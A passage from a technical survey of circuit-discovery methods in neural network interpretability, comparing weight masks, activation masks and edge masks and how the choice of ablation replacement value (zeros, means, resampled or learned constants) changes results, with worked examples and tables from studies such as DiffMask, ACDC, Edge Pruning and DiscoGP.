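3. Replace the masked tokens with a learned vector b and run the network again.
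4. Train the classifiers and b to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the output within a set distance of the original.

A classifier can safely mask a token only if the hidden states contain enough information to tell that the token is irrelevant. In the digit task, classifiers given only the input embeddings could not mask any digits, because a digit's embedding does not contain information about which digits the question is about. Classifiers given the next layer kept every 8 and 1, the digits the question was about, and masked the rest.

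A second version masks the hidden states, with a different b for each layer. The digit network was small enough for the researchers to work out which hidden states it needed, so they could check the result. The average divergence from the correct answer was 0.00 for DiffMask and between 0.18 and 0.27 for four other methods, including exact deletion.

DiffMask also gives a rough idea of how many layers a large network takes to rule something out. On a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, its classifiers could discard the name of the team's hotel only after 13 to 16 layers of a 24-layer BERT model.

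These masks cover whole token vectors, so they locate information by token and layer but not by neuron. They also depend on the classifiers. A classifier may keep a token because the network still needs it, or because the classifier is too weak to decode the hidden states.

### Changing a verb with five units

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, trained one mask for all inputs and applied it to individual units. They looked for the fewest units whose replacement would change the output in a chosen way, which reverses the aim of removing as much as possible without changing the output.

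Their network was an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, or 1,300 in total. In one task the aim was to make it prefer "admires" where it had preferred "admire", or the reverse. They trained the mask m and the values b together to minimise

p(preferred word) / p(alternative)

with hard concrete gates and a limit on the number of units replaced. An intervention succeeds when this ratio falls below 1. In a second task they switched the pronoun in sentences such as "The economist laughed because he", where the occupation does not reveal anyone's gender.

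They applied the replacement either at one time step, when the network read the subject, or at every step before the word in question. To check that the chosen units did nothing else, they added a term to the loss:

(1/T) Σₜ KL(original prediction at t ‖ changed prediction at t)

T is the number of positions in the sentence. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical, so the term penalises any change to the network's predictions for the other words.

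| Task | Replaced at | Units | Success | KL without the term | KL with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | one step | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Verb number | every step | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Pronoun | one step | 5.7 | 95.8% | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | every step | 3.3 | 100% | 0.104 | 0.075 |

The unit counts and success rates are averages over runs that included the term. The result for verbs at one step also held in five networks trained from different starting points, which averaged 88.7% success and 4.7 units.

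De Cao and colleagues found that the term made little difference to accuracy or to the number of units, and took this as a sign that specialised neurons handle these phenomena. That seems fair for replacement at one step. But for replacement at every step, the term cut the divergence for verbs by nearly two thirds, so the search without it had been disturbing other predictions. The term is also a fairly weak test of whether the units do anything else. The sentences came from fixed templates with small vocabularies, so the test would not detect a function that a unit has only in other kinds of text.

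The search found different units depending on whether it replaced them at every time step or at only one. When it replaced them at every step, the units included 776 and 988, which Lakretz and colleagues had identified in the same network by zeroing units one at a time. It found neither with replacement at one step, and the two lists share only three of their six units. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the one-step units start a memory of the subject's number, which other units then hold.

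The replacement values also affect what the experiment can show. For unit 776, the search learned a value of −1.00 to produce a singular verb and 0.52 to produce a plural one. An LSTM unit's output lies between −1 and 1, so the singular value is at the lower limit. Replacing the output with this value gives the unit a specific signal rather than switching it off. The experiment therefore shows that a handful of units is enough to control the verb, but not that the network normally relies on only those units.

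### Four values for one unit

More often, researchers want b to be neutral, so that the unit carries no information. They usually set b to zero, the unit's average activation, its activation on another input, or a learned constant. These choices can give very different results even when they remove the same information.

Suppose a unit's activation h is 2, 5, 6 and 7 on four equally common inputs, and the next layer computes y = ReLU(4 − h). The normal output is then 2 on the first input and 0 on the others. We can measure the unit's importance by replacing h and averaging the squared difference between the new output and the normal one.

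| Replacement | Value of h | Output y | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled | 2, 5, 6 or 7 at random | 2 or 0 | 1.5 |
| Learned constant | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

None of these values carries any information about the input, yet replacing the unit's activation with zero makes the unit look 17 times as important as replacing it with the learned constant. Zero causes such a large error because it produces an output of 4, twice the largest value the network normally computes. The mean does better, giving the correct output on three of the four inputs, but it gives the wrong output on the one input where the unit makes a difference.

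A researcher can also take the replacement value from a matched input instead of a random one. If each matched input produces almost the same activation as the original, the error will be close to 0 and the unit will look unimportant, even though the next layer still receives most of the original information.

### Moving subnetwork probing from weights to activations

In an early comparison of these choices, Conmy and colleagues tested their own method, ACDC, against subnetwork probing, the weight-mask method of Cao and colleagues. ACDC works backwards from the output without learning a mask. It cuts one edge at a time and restores the edge if the cut changes the network's predictions by more than a set threshold.

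Conmy and colleagues wanted both methods to use corrupted activations, meaning values the network computes on a similar prompt where the behaviour is absent. For the Mary and John sentence, the corrupted prompt has the same structure but different names. Subnetwork probing could not use such values, because multiplying a head's weights by a smaller number only moves its output closer to zero. They therefore put the mask on the activations, with the corrupted activations as replacement values. They also dropped the classifier that Cao and colleagues had trained on top of the network, and trained the mask to reproduce the full network's predictions.

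They then tested how well each method recovered five known circuits. Three came from earlier studies of language models: the Mary and John task, the Python documentation task, and "greater-than", where a model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The other two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. The scores below are areas under a curve, where 1 is perfect recovery. Conmy and colleagues drew the curves pessimistically, so a poor result can fall well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

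| Task | Subnetwork probing, corrupted | Subnetwork probing, zero | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Python documentation | 0.937 | 0.428 | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Tracr, proportion of x's | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.193 | 0.801 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Corrupted values did better on all three language tasks, and zeros did better on both compiled programs. The language results may partly reflect the choice of reference circuits, because the researchers who found them by hand had also used activations from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Only the compiled circuits are certain to be correct. However, compiled networks are also where zero is most likely to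 mean "no signal", which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Conmy and colleagues also tested a small model on completing repeated phrases. They had no reference circuit for this task, so they measured how closely subgraphs of different sizes matched the model's predictions. Zeros again generally gave closer matches with all the methods. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that zeros might disable parts of the network that work against the task.

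A control experiment makes the result less convincing. The model's weights were scrambled so that it could no longer do the task, and the scrambled model was then searched for subgraphs that reproduced the original model's predictions. Subnetwork probing could still improve the match when it used zeros, and to some extent when it used corrupted values. A good match under zeros may therefore come partly from the search.

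### Do zeros remove too much, or other values too little?

The main objection to replacing activations with zeros is that it puts the network into states it never normally reaches. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and repeats the experiments with mean activations. Conmy and colleagues cite the argument that means are also too far from anything the network could compute, which leaves activations from other inputs as the only realistic choice.

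Yu and colleagues, who developed DiscoGP, a joint search over weights and edges, disagree. They consider zeroing the strictest test because it removes a part completely, while patched values keep "vestiges" of the original input. If a circuit works only while the rest of the network supplies plausible signals, it has not been shown to perform the task by itself.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) later tried to measure these traces in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. They compared normal signals with their replacements using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Across three groups of tasks, the similarity was 0.88 to 0.95 for means, 0.91 to 0.996 for values from corrupted inputs, and 0.56 to 0.60 for random values. They conclude that means and values from corrupted inputs may retain a lot of task-related information.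 Their own circuits kept nearly all of the model's accuracy when everything else was set to zero.

High similarity is weak evidence of this, though. Suppose the signal (10, 1) leads to the answer "Mary" and (10, −1) leads to "John". Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though replacing one with the other flips the sign of the second coordinate and so changes the answer. A mean over all the task's prompts contains no information about which prompt the network is processing, however similar it is to the normal signal.

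Yu and colleagues are right that replacing activations from one prompt with those from another preserves the information the prompts share. In the Mary and John task, both the normal and the corrupted prompts contain names and call for a name at the end. The resulting circuit can explain why the model chooses Mary over John, but it may leave out whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Setting activations to zero removes this shared information too, so it suits a researcher who wants a circuit that can do the whole task alone.

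Zeroing is not always the strictest test. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) traced individual predictions of a GPT-2-sized model to small sets of components, then kept only those components and replaced all the others. The model still made the same prediction 33% of the time when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were means and 3% when they were resampled values. This happens because most of what this model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that effect, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model.

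This matters for Oskin's claim that eight components are enough to produce a typical prediction, because that test also zeroed the other components at the same position. Zeroing can't fully explain the result, since eight random components didn't produce the right token in any of the 115 predictions tested. But with a less favourable replacement, a typical prediction might well need more than eight components.

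### Learning the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead ask how well the model could have done without the component. This requires replacing the component's value with one that carries no information about the input, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Zeros, means and randomly resampled values all meet the first condition, but a value from a matched prompt does not, because it depends on the original input and may reveal some of it.

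Replacing an activation can do harm in two ways. It can remove useful information, which Li and Janson call deletion, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another or push it into a state that never came up in training. Only the harm from deletion measures the component's importance. In the small example above, replacing with zeros gives an error of 13, of which at most 0.75 comes from deletion and at least 12.25 from spoofing.

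Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(Mₐ(x), M(x))]

where M(x) is the full model's output, Mₐ(x) is the output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss and E is the average over the task's inputs. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss. Any such replacement amounts to drawing a constant at random, perhaps the same one every time. Each constant does at least as badly as a*, so their average does too. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

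They tested the method on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. If their reasoning is right, most of the damage in a typical ablation experiment comes from the replacement value rather than the missing component.

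The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from matched prompts, which they consider the best older method when suitable prompts exist. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for means and resampling, and 0.590 for zeros.

For circuits, Li and Janson trained the constants together with a mask over edges. At 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, the loss with these constants was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. They also compared learned circuits with those researchers had found by hand. Under the older replacements, a learned circuit with fewer edges could have a loss 84% to 85% lower than the hand-made circuit's on this task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss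 only 29% lower. Li and Janson count this in their method's favour, because the hand-made circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model and should be close to the best available.

That seems reasonable for measuring single components. For circuits, it is less clear that the lowest loss gives the most accurate account, because the constants are fitted to help the circuit perform. If the right answer hardly varies across a task, a learned constant could supply much of it. A learned constant may also be an unrealistic activation. In the small example, the best value is 3.5, which the unit does not produce for any input, so the objection about states the network never reaches applies here too.

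### Replacing a few parts or nearly all of them

Some later studies found that the replacement value made little difference. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a language model saw sums whose answers were all one too high and continued the pattern. The researchers replaced the outputs of certain attention heads with zeros, means or the heads' outputs on an ordinary sum. Each replacement returned the model to ordinary addition, with accuracy falling to 0% on the shifted sums and rising to 100% on normal ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how likely they were to act as backups in the Mary and John task. The ranking stayed stable whether the replacement values were zeros, means, resampled values or random noise with matching statistics.

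Both studies replaced a small part of the network and left the rest running. Oskin's results suggest that this is why their results were stable. When Oskin replaced the components behind a prediction, the prediction changed 81% of the time with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. The figures of 33%, 5% and 3% came from keeping those same components and replacing everything else.

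*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It replaces the activations of edges outside a circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, and some of its circuits fail completely when means are used instead. On the Python documentation task, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 with means, although a 512-edge circuit in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits that still worked when the replacement changed generally kept most of the network's edges. The researchers think sensitivity probably grows with the number of edges replaced.

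If so, the choice of value matters most for the masks that researchers use to find small, faithful circuits, because these masks replace nearly everything. De Cao and colleagues replaced about five of 1,300 units, so this problem should affect their results less, although their results depend on b in the different way described above.

The choice of replacement can also produce a misleading finding about how a network is organised. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different bands of inputs and found that each did slightly better on its own band, as if the network had a specialised circuit for each. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values, but in none with means. It disappeared with zeros, and in two models it reversed. The result with means is harder to interpret, because the core shared by all the circuits had almost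 no accuracy left in the larger models. Still, the researchers conclude that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

The same study shows how much the mask's location can matter when the replacement value stays the same. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing whole sources left accuracy at 35% to 90%, while zeroing individual edges left it at 0.5% at most.

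Researchers who use matched prompts must still decide how to build them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, while looking for the circuit that detects repeats. The choice affected the mechanism it found less than the size of the circuit, so circuit sizes from different studies are hard to compare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by evaluating a circuit only together with a stated rule for what the researcher replaces and where the new values come from.

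### From an effect to a role

Even with a well-chosen replacement, the measured effect of losing a component includes the rest of the network's reaction. One head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If a researcher silences an earlier head that promotes "Mary", the later head suppresses "Mary" less, which partly makes up for the loss and makes the earlier head look less important than it was. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of self-repair undermines the usual inference from an ablation's effect to a component's contribution.

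Replacing a component's activation with zero, a mean or a resampled value is the same kind of intervention, but the size of the change can differ. That size depends on the data, and with zeros or means it varies from prompt to prompt. The same replacement rule may therefore change two heads' activations by different amounts, which makes their effects hard to compare directly.

A large effect can be misleading too. Oskin describes a unit that ablation showed to be necessary for one prediction, even though the predicted token was far from the top of the list of tokens the unit promotes. Anyone who named the unit's role from the ablation alone would have got it wrong.

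## When the two masks are the same operation and when they differ

Switching off signals and switching off weights can have exactly the same effect. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and put a gate on every input and every output. Let r be the list of input gates and c the list of output gates, where 1 leaves a signal on and 0 replaces it with zero. Output i is then

cᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ xⱼ = Σⱼ (cᵢ rⱼ Wᵢⱼ) xⱼ

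On the right-hand side the inputs are back to normal, and cᵢrⱼ multiplies the weight from input j to output i. For the whole layer,

c ⊙ (W(r ⊙ x)) = (W ⊙ crᵀ)x

where crᵀ is the matrix with cᵢrⱼ in row i and column j. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the same list r, so it has rank one (or rank zero if everything is off). An activation mask that replaces signals with zeros is therefore a weight mask of a restricted kind.

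The identity is older than its use in interpretability. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) describes a method that uses it to run several versions of a network from one set of shared weights, with separate input and output multipliers for each version. Dropout and DropConnect are a similar pair of training methods. Dropout disables random units, while DropConnect disables random weights, and *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (2019) calls DropConnect the generalised version of Dropout.

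### Most weight masks are out of reach

A weight mask on a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 switches, one for each weight. An activation mask on the same matrix has 1,536 switches, one for each of its 768 inputs and 768 outputs.

Gates on n inputs and m outputs can produce (2ⁿ − 1)(2ᵐ − 1) + 1 different weight masks, because we can either leave on at least one input and at least one output, or turn everything off. For a 2 by 2 matrix, this gives 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 of the 16 possible masks. These ten keep everything, nothing, one row, one column or one weight. The other six are the two diagonals and the four masks that remove a single weight. For the 768 by 768 matrix, gates can produce about 2¹⁵³⁶ of the 2⁵⁸⁹⁸²⁴ possible masks.

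Suppose W has rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), and x = (1, 1). The unmasked output Wx is (5, 5), and a weight mask that keeps only the diagonal changes it to (2, 2). No binary activation mask on the inputs and outputs can produce (2, 2), because the first output equals 2 only when x₁ is kept and x₂ is set to zero. The second output is then 3, or 0 if it is masked too.

Fractional gates of 0.4 on both outputs match the diagonal mask's output of (2, 2) on that input, but not in general. On the input (1, 0), the gates give (0.8, 1.2), while the diagonal mask gives (2, 0).

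The diagonal mask keeps the paths from x₁ to the first output and from x₂ to the second, and cuts the connections between them. Csordás and colleagues describe units as wires because of cases like this. A weight mask can separate such paths because it effectively gives each output its own set of input gates, whereas an activation mask makes all the outputs share one set.

### Gates in a transformer layer

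In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) work out the equivalence for a whole transformer layer. They mask only the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, so a switched-off weight returns to its value before fine-tuning rather than to zero, but the algebra is the same.

They use eight lists of gates per layer. Three are for the MLP, with one each for the channels it reads from the residual stream, its hidden neurons and the channels it writes to. The gate on a hidden neuron masks the weights into and out of that neuron. The other five are for attention, with one each for the channels it reads, the channels it writes to, its queries, its keys and its values. (A head compares queries with keys to determine which token positions to read from, then copies the values from those positions.) Switching off a channel that attention reads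 removes it from the inputs to the queries, keys and values together.

The value gates also mask the weights applied to the values afterwards. A head mixes values across token positions but not across channels, so a value channel that is zero at every position stays zero after mixing.

In a layer the size of those in GPT-2 small, the eight lists contain 8,448 gates, which control matrices with 7,077,888 weights in total. Gates on neighbouring matrices are also tied together, which rules out more weight masks.

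### Removing the weights into a unit or out of it

Setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect on the rest of the network as setting its activation to zero, because later parts of the network receive nothing from the unit in either case. If its incoming weights are set to zero instead, a unit that computes f(w·x + b) outputs the constant f(b). The earlier example, ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), would then output 1 for every input. This is equivalent to an activation mask with a replacement value of 1, except that the unit's bias determines the value rather than the experimenter. Masking the bias too would make this unit output 0, but a sigmoid unit would output 0.5.

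Attention heads have a similar complication. If a mask removes all of a head's query weights, and the queries have no biases, every position gets the same score. The head then averages the values at all the positions it can attend to, so it still passes on information about the input.

In practice, weight masks seldom remove a whole unit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* points out that a neuron stays active unless the mask removes all its incoming connections. It found that DiscoGP, Yu and colleagues' joint search over weights and edges, removed at most 0.1% of the MLP neurons in each of two tasks, the Mary and John task and one about choosing "he" or "she".

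Yu and colleagues describe pruning as equivalent to replacing activations with zeros. This is true when the mask removes a part's entire output, but not when it removes only some of a unit's weights or only the incoming ones.

### Constants become biases

Replacing an activation with a constant other than zero is also a fixed edit to the network. Suppose the next layer computes Wh + b before its nonlinearity, and we replace hⱼ with a constant k. Then

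Wh + b becomes W′h′ + (b + kWⱼ)

where Wⱼ is the column of weights leaving unit j, and W′ and h′ are W and h without that unit. The constant's contribution never changes, so it can be part of the bias. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) noted this equivalence, and *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses it to remove neurons while keeping their average contribution.

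In the earlier example, where the next layer computed ReLU(4 − h), replacing h with its mean of 5 changes the bias from 4 to −1, and replacing it with the learned constant 3.5 changes the bias to 0.5. The dispute over zeros, means and learned constants is therefore partly about which biases the remaining network should have. A weight mask cannot make these changes to the bias because it can only set existing parameters to zero.

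*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) extends the result to replacements that depend on the input, provided they are a constant plus a weighted sum of the remaining units. If h₃ has an outgoing weight of 4 and we replace h₃ with 2h₁ + 1, we can add 8 to h₁'s outgoing weight and 4 to the bias. The network again needs no mask when it runs, but this edit increases a weight, so it is more than masking.

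Resampling doesn't correspond to any fixed weight edit, because each new value of h gives the next layer a different bias. In the example, values of 2, 5, 6 and 7 give biases of 2, −1, −2 and −3, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. When the replacement comes from a matched prompt, the output depends on that prompt as well as the original one, whereas a network with edited weights receives only the original.

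### One token position or all of them

Unlike a weight mask, an activation mask can act at a single token position, but most automated methods don't use this option. If the mask is the same at every position and the replacement is one constant, the mask is equivalent to a fixed edit to the model.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested whether adding an edge's importance scores across positions can hide its importance. In GPT-2 small, an edge can help with the Mary and John task at one position and hurt at another, so its scores can cancel out. They ranked edges by this total and by a total that ignores the signs, and the two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. When they used the same scoring method on different samples of data, the lists differed by 3.9%. Adding scores can also favour edges that matter slightly at many positions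 over an edge that matters a lot at one.

On the "greater-than" task, circuits that distinguished token positions had orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that did not, and were about as faithful. The comparison was simple because every prompt had the same number of tokens and each position played the same role in all of them. In ordinary text, the fifth token might be a subject in one sentence and a verb in the next. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and locate edges by span. The resulting circuits still gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignored position, but a person or a language model has to choose the labels.

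### What normalisation does to the rest

Each transformer layer rescales the residual stream before reading it. Elhage and colleagues treat this normalisation as mergeable into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input, and this factor matters for masks.

RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the square root of its average squared entry. It turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13). If we switch off the second channel after normalisation, the layer receives (0.85, 0). If we switch it off before, the layer receives (1.41, 0), because the divisor is smaller. Only switching off the channel after normalisation is equivalent to masking the layer's input weights. Switching it off before also multiplies the first channel by 1.67, and this factor depends on the input, so no fixed weight mask could reproduce it. *Weight-sparse transformers have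 interpretable circuits* (2025) places its masks on a layer's inputs immediately after RMSNorm, which preserves the equivalence.

The problem does not go away when a researcher removes an entire head. Deleting the head's output weights and zeroing its output are still the same operation, but either one changes the scale of everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, study the effect on the score of the correct next token. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other part reacts, the score changes by

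(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the correct token scores 15 and the head contributes 0.5 to that score. Without rescaling, removing the head would lower the score by 0.5. With rescaling, the score falls by only 0.21 if S/S′ is 1.02, and rises by about 0.23 if S/S′ is 1.05. In the second case, the head appears to have lowered the score even though its contribution was positive.

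Rushing and Nanda found such increases in Pythia-160M, a small language model, when they zeroed a head that had only normalisation after it. For another head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% with means and on 90.66% with resampled values. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair, so a small effect from a mask does not always mean that other heads have taken over.

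### Edge masks

Neither kind of mask can easily remove the connection between two distant parts of a transformer. A part that reads the residual stream receives the sum of all earlier outputs. If its input weights are Wᵥ and the earlier outputs are y₁, y₂ and so on, it computes

Wᵥ(y₁ + y₂ + …) = Wᵥy₁ + Wᵥy₂ + …

Each term on the right is an edge from one writer to this reader. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general rule that wherever a part computes f(a + b), the graph has an edge from a to f and an edge from b to f.

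Suppose two writers add 2 and 3 to a single channel, and two readers each multiply that channel by 1, so both readers receive 5. Cutting the edge from the first writer to the first reader should leave the first reader with 3 and the second with 5. Masking the first writer's output weight or its activation leaves both readers with 3, while masking the first reader's input weight leaves them with 0 and 5. No weight belongs to this edge alone, because the writer's weight is shared across all readers and the reader's weight is shared across all writers.

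An exception occurs when a writer has some channels to itself. Masking a reader's input weights for those channels then removes that writer's input to the reader. Heads can write to separate subspaces of the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues note, but this isn't always enough, because a mask of 0s and 1s can only select individual channels and the subspaces need not line up with them.

Each edge has something like a weight, although the network doesn't store it. If a writer computes yᵤ = Wᵤaᵤ and the reader multiplies its input by Wᵥ, the writer's effect on the reader is (WᵥWᵤ)aᵤ. Elhage and colleagues call the product WᵥWᵤ virtual weights. Apart from normalisation, replacing an edge's signal with zeros is the same as setting all the virtual weights between the two parts to zero. We can also treat an ordinary weight as an edge between two units in neighbouring layers, so the boundary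 between weight masks and edge masks depends on which parts of the network we treat as nodes.

Edge masks include masks on whole components as a special case. For example, cutting every edge that leaves an attention head has the same effect as replacing the head's output everywhere.

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a mask over edges by gradient descent. They give each edge from a writer j to a reader i a gate zⱼᵢ, and the reader receives

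Σⱼ (zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ)

where the replacement value ỹⱼ is the writer's output on a corrupted prompt. The training works as follows.

1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every part.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, keeping all the outputs in a list instead of adding them together.
3. Build a separate input for each reader from the list, using that reader's own gates.
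4. Adjust the gates so that the final predictions stay close to the full model's while the number of edges falls towards a target.
5. Round the gates to 0 or 1.

The list is necessary because the readers no longer share one residual stream, but keeping it takes a lot of memory. The gates are the hard concrete gates described earlier. Bhaskar and colleagues started with gates on edges only, and found that training often stalled before the circuit became very sparse. They then gave each writer its own gate, which can turn off all of that writer's edges together.

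In a test on GPT-2 small with 30 sentence templates for the Mary and John task, the method found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that was as faithful as the best comparable ACDC circuit, which needed 3.2%. The method also perfectly recovered both of the Tracr circuits described earlier, using zeros as replacements. ACDC had already done so, so this result doesn't show which method is better.

Edge Pruning also scales better to large datasets. With about 3.4% of edges kept, it took 51 minutes on 100,000 examples and reached a KL divergence of 0.20 from the full model. ACDC took over 11 hours on 400 examples and reached 0.88.

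Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to the language model CodeLlama-13B, using logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". They compared prompts that gave instructions with prompts that gave worked examples.

| Network | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
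| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The overlap suggests that the model uses many of the same components for both kinds of prompt. But accuracy overstates how closely the circuit matches the full model. With instructions, the first circuit's accuracy was within 2.75 points of the full model's, yet the two gave the same answer only 90% of the time.

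The circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges, but every head or MLP layer it includes keeps all its weights. An edge mask shows which parts communicate, but not what happens inside them. Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### From single weights to whole layers

Leaving edges aside, we can put the possible masks on a scale according to how much each switch controls. For one layer the size of GPT-2 small's, the choices are:

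| One switch for each | Number of switches |
|---|---|
| Weight | 7,077,888 |
| Unit or channel, using Lin and colleagues' gates | 8,448 |
| Attention head, or the whole MLP layer | 13 |
| Attention layer or MLP layer | 2 |

If masked activations are replaced with zeros and the same mask is used at every position, masking a larger part of the network is the same as masking a group of weights that must all be kept or all be removed. Masking a head, for example, removes 196,608 weights. The choice of group sizes is somewhat arbitrary, and Cao and colleagues also tried masking blocks of 6, 24 or 192 weights within a neuron.

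A coarse mask can be enough to preserve performance on a task. Cao and colleagues got high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and parsing with only 72 switches, one for each matrix in BERT's main body. However, the classifier they trained on top could have adapted to whichever matrices remained. A switch that covers a whole matrix also gives little information about where the function is within it.

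The number of edges grows much faster than the number of parts as a model is divided into smaller parts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. If we count a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs, these parts have 32,491 edges, including those from the model's input and to its output. If we treated each MLP neuron as a separate part, there would be about 623 million edges between neurons in different layers, several times the number of weights in the model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* gives this growth as the reason edge methods usually stop at heads and MLP layers. Its method masks neurons directly rather than edges, and uses between a third and an eleventh of the memory of earlier methods.

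Asiaee proposes that two networks computing exactly the same function should be simplified in the same way. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. On/off masks pass this test because setting the activation or the weights to zero has the same effect in the original and rescaled networks. Choosing which units to remove by how much their activations vary fails the test. When Asiaee rescaled units at random, the overlap between the sets of units this rule kept fell to 0.35, about what random choices would give.

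Residual channels fail the test even with on/off masks. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change what the model does (again setting normalisation aside). Suppose a head writes (1, 0) to two channels. After a 45-degree rotation it writes about (0.71, 0.71). Masking the first channel removes the head's whole signal in the original network but only one of its two components in the rotated one. Masks on single weights that read from or write to the stream have the same problem, but masks on heads, MLP neurons and the edges between them do not, because rotating the stream leaves each part's total contribution intact.

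## What the two kinds of mask found in the same networks

Weight masks and activation masks often seem to give conflicting results, but the studies usually also use different networks and tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the mask is the reason. A few studies avoid this problem by using several kinds of mask on one network. In the most thorough of these, Yu and colleagues compared masks on weights, masks on edges, and both together in GPT-2 small. In the 2024 version, they also masked whole attention heads.

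### Weights, edges and both together

DiscoGP searches over weights and edges jointly, giving each weight and each edge its own score. Its size penalty is the average keep probability of the weights plus that of the edges. GPT-2 small has about 85 million maskable weights and 32,000 edges, so cutting one edge lowers the penalty as much as deleting roughly 2,600 weights.

Yu and colleagues used three groups of tasks. The first consists of six grammatical agreement tasks from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical. The second is the Mary and John task. The third covers 12 kinds of fact from the PARAREL dataset, such as capital cities and native languages, restricted to facts that GPT-2 gets right. They set everything outside the subnetwork to zero and averaged the results of five runs. For comparison, they included ACDC and EAP, a faster relative of ACDC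 that estimates the effect of cutting each edge.

| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge mask | Weight mask | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 83.3% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 81.0% | 95.3% | 87.9% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| "this sketch" | 85.3% | 85.7% | 83.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| "those cacti" | 62.7% | 60.0% | 67.1% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| "those good documentaries" | 82.4% | 83.5% | 50.3% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
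| "this lost foot" | 50.2% | 60.7% | 56.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Mary and John | 51.6% | 58.3% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Facts | 1.0% | 0.9% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.1% |

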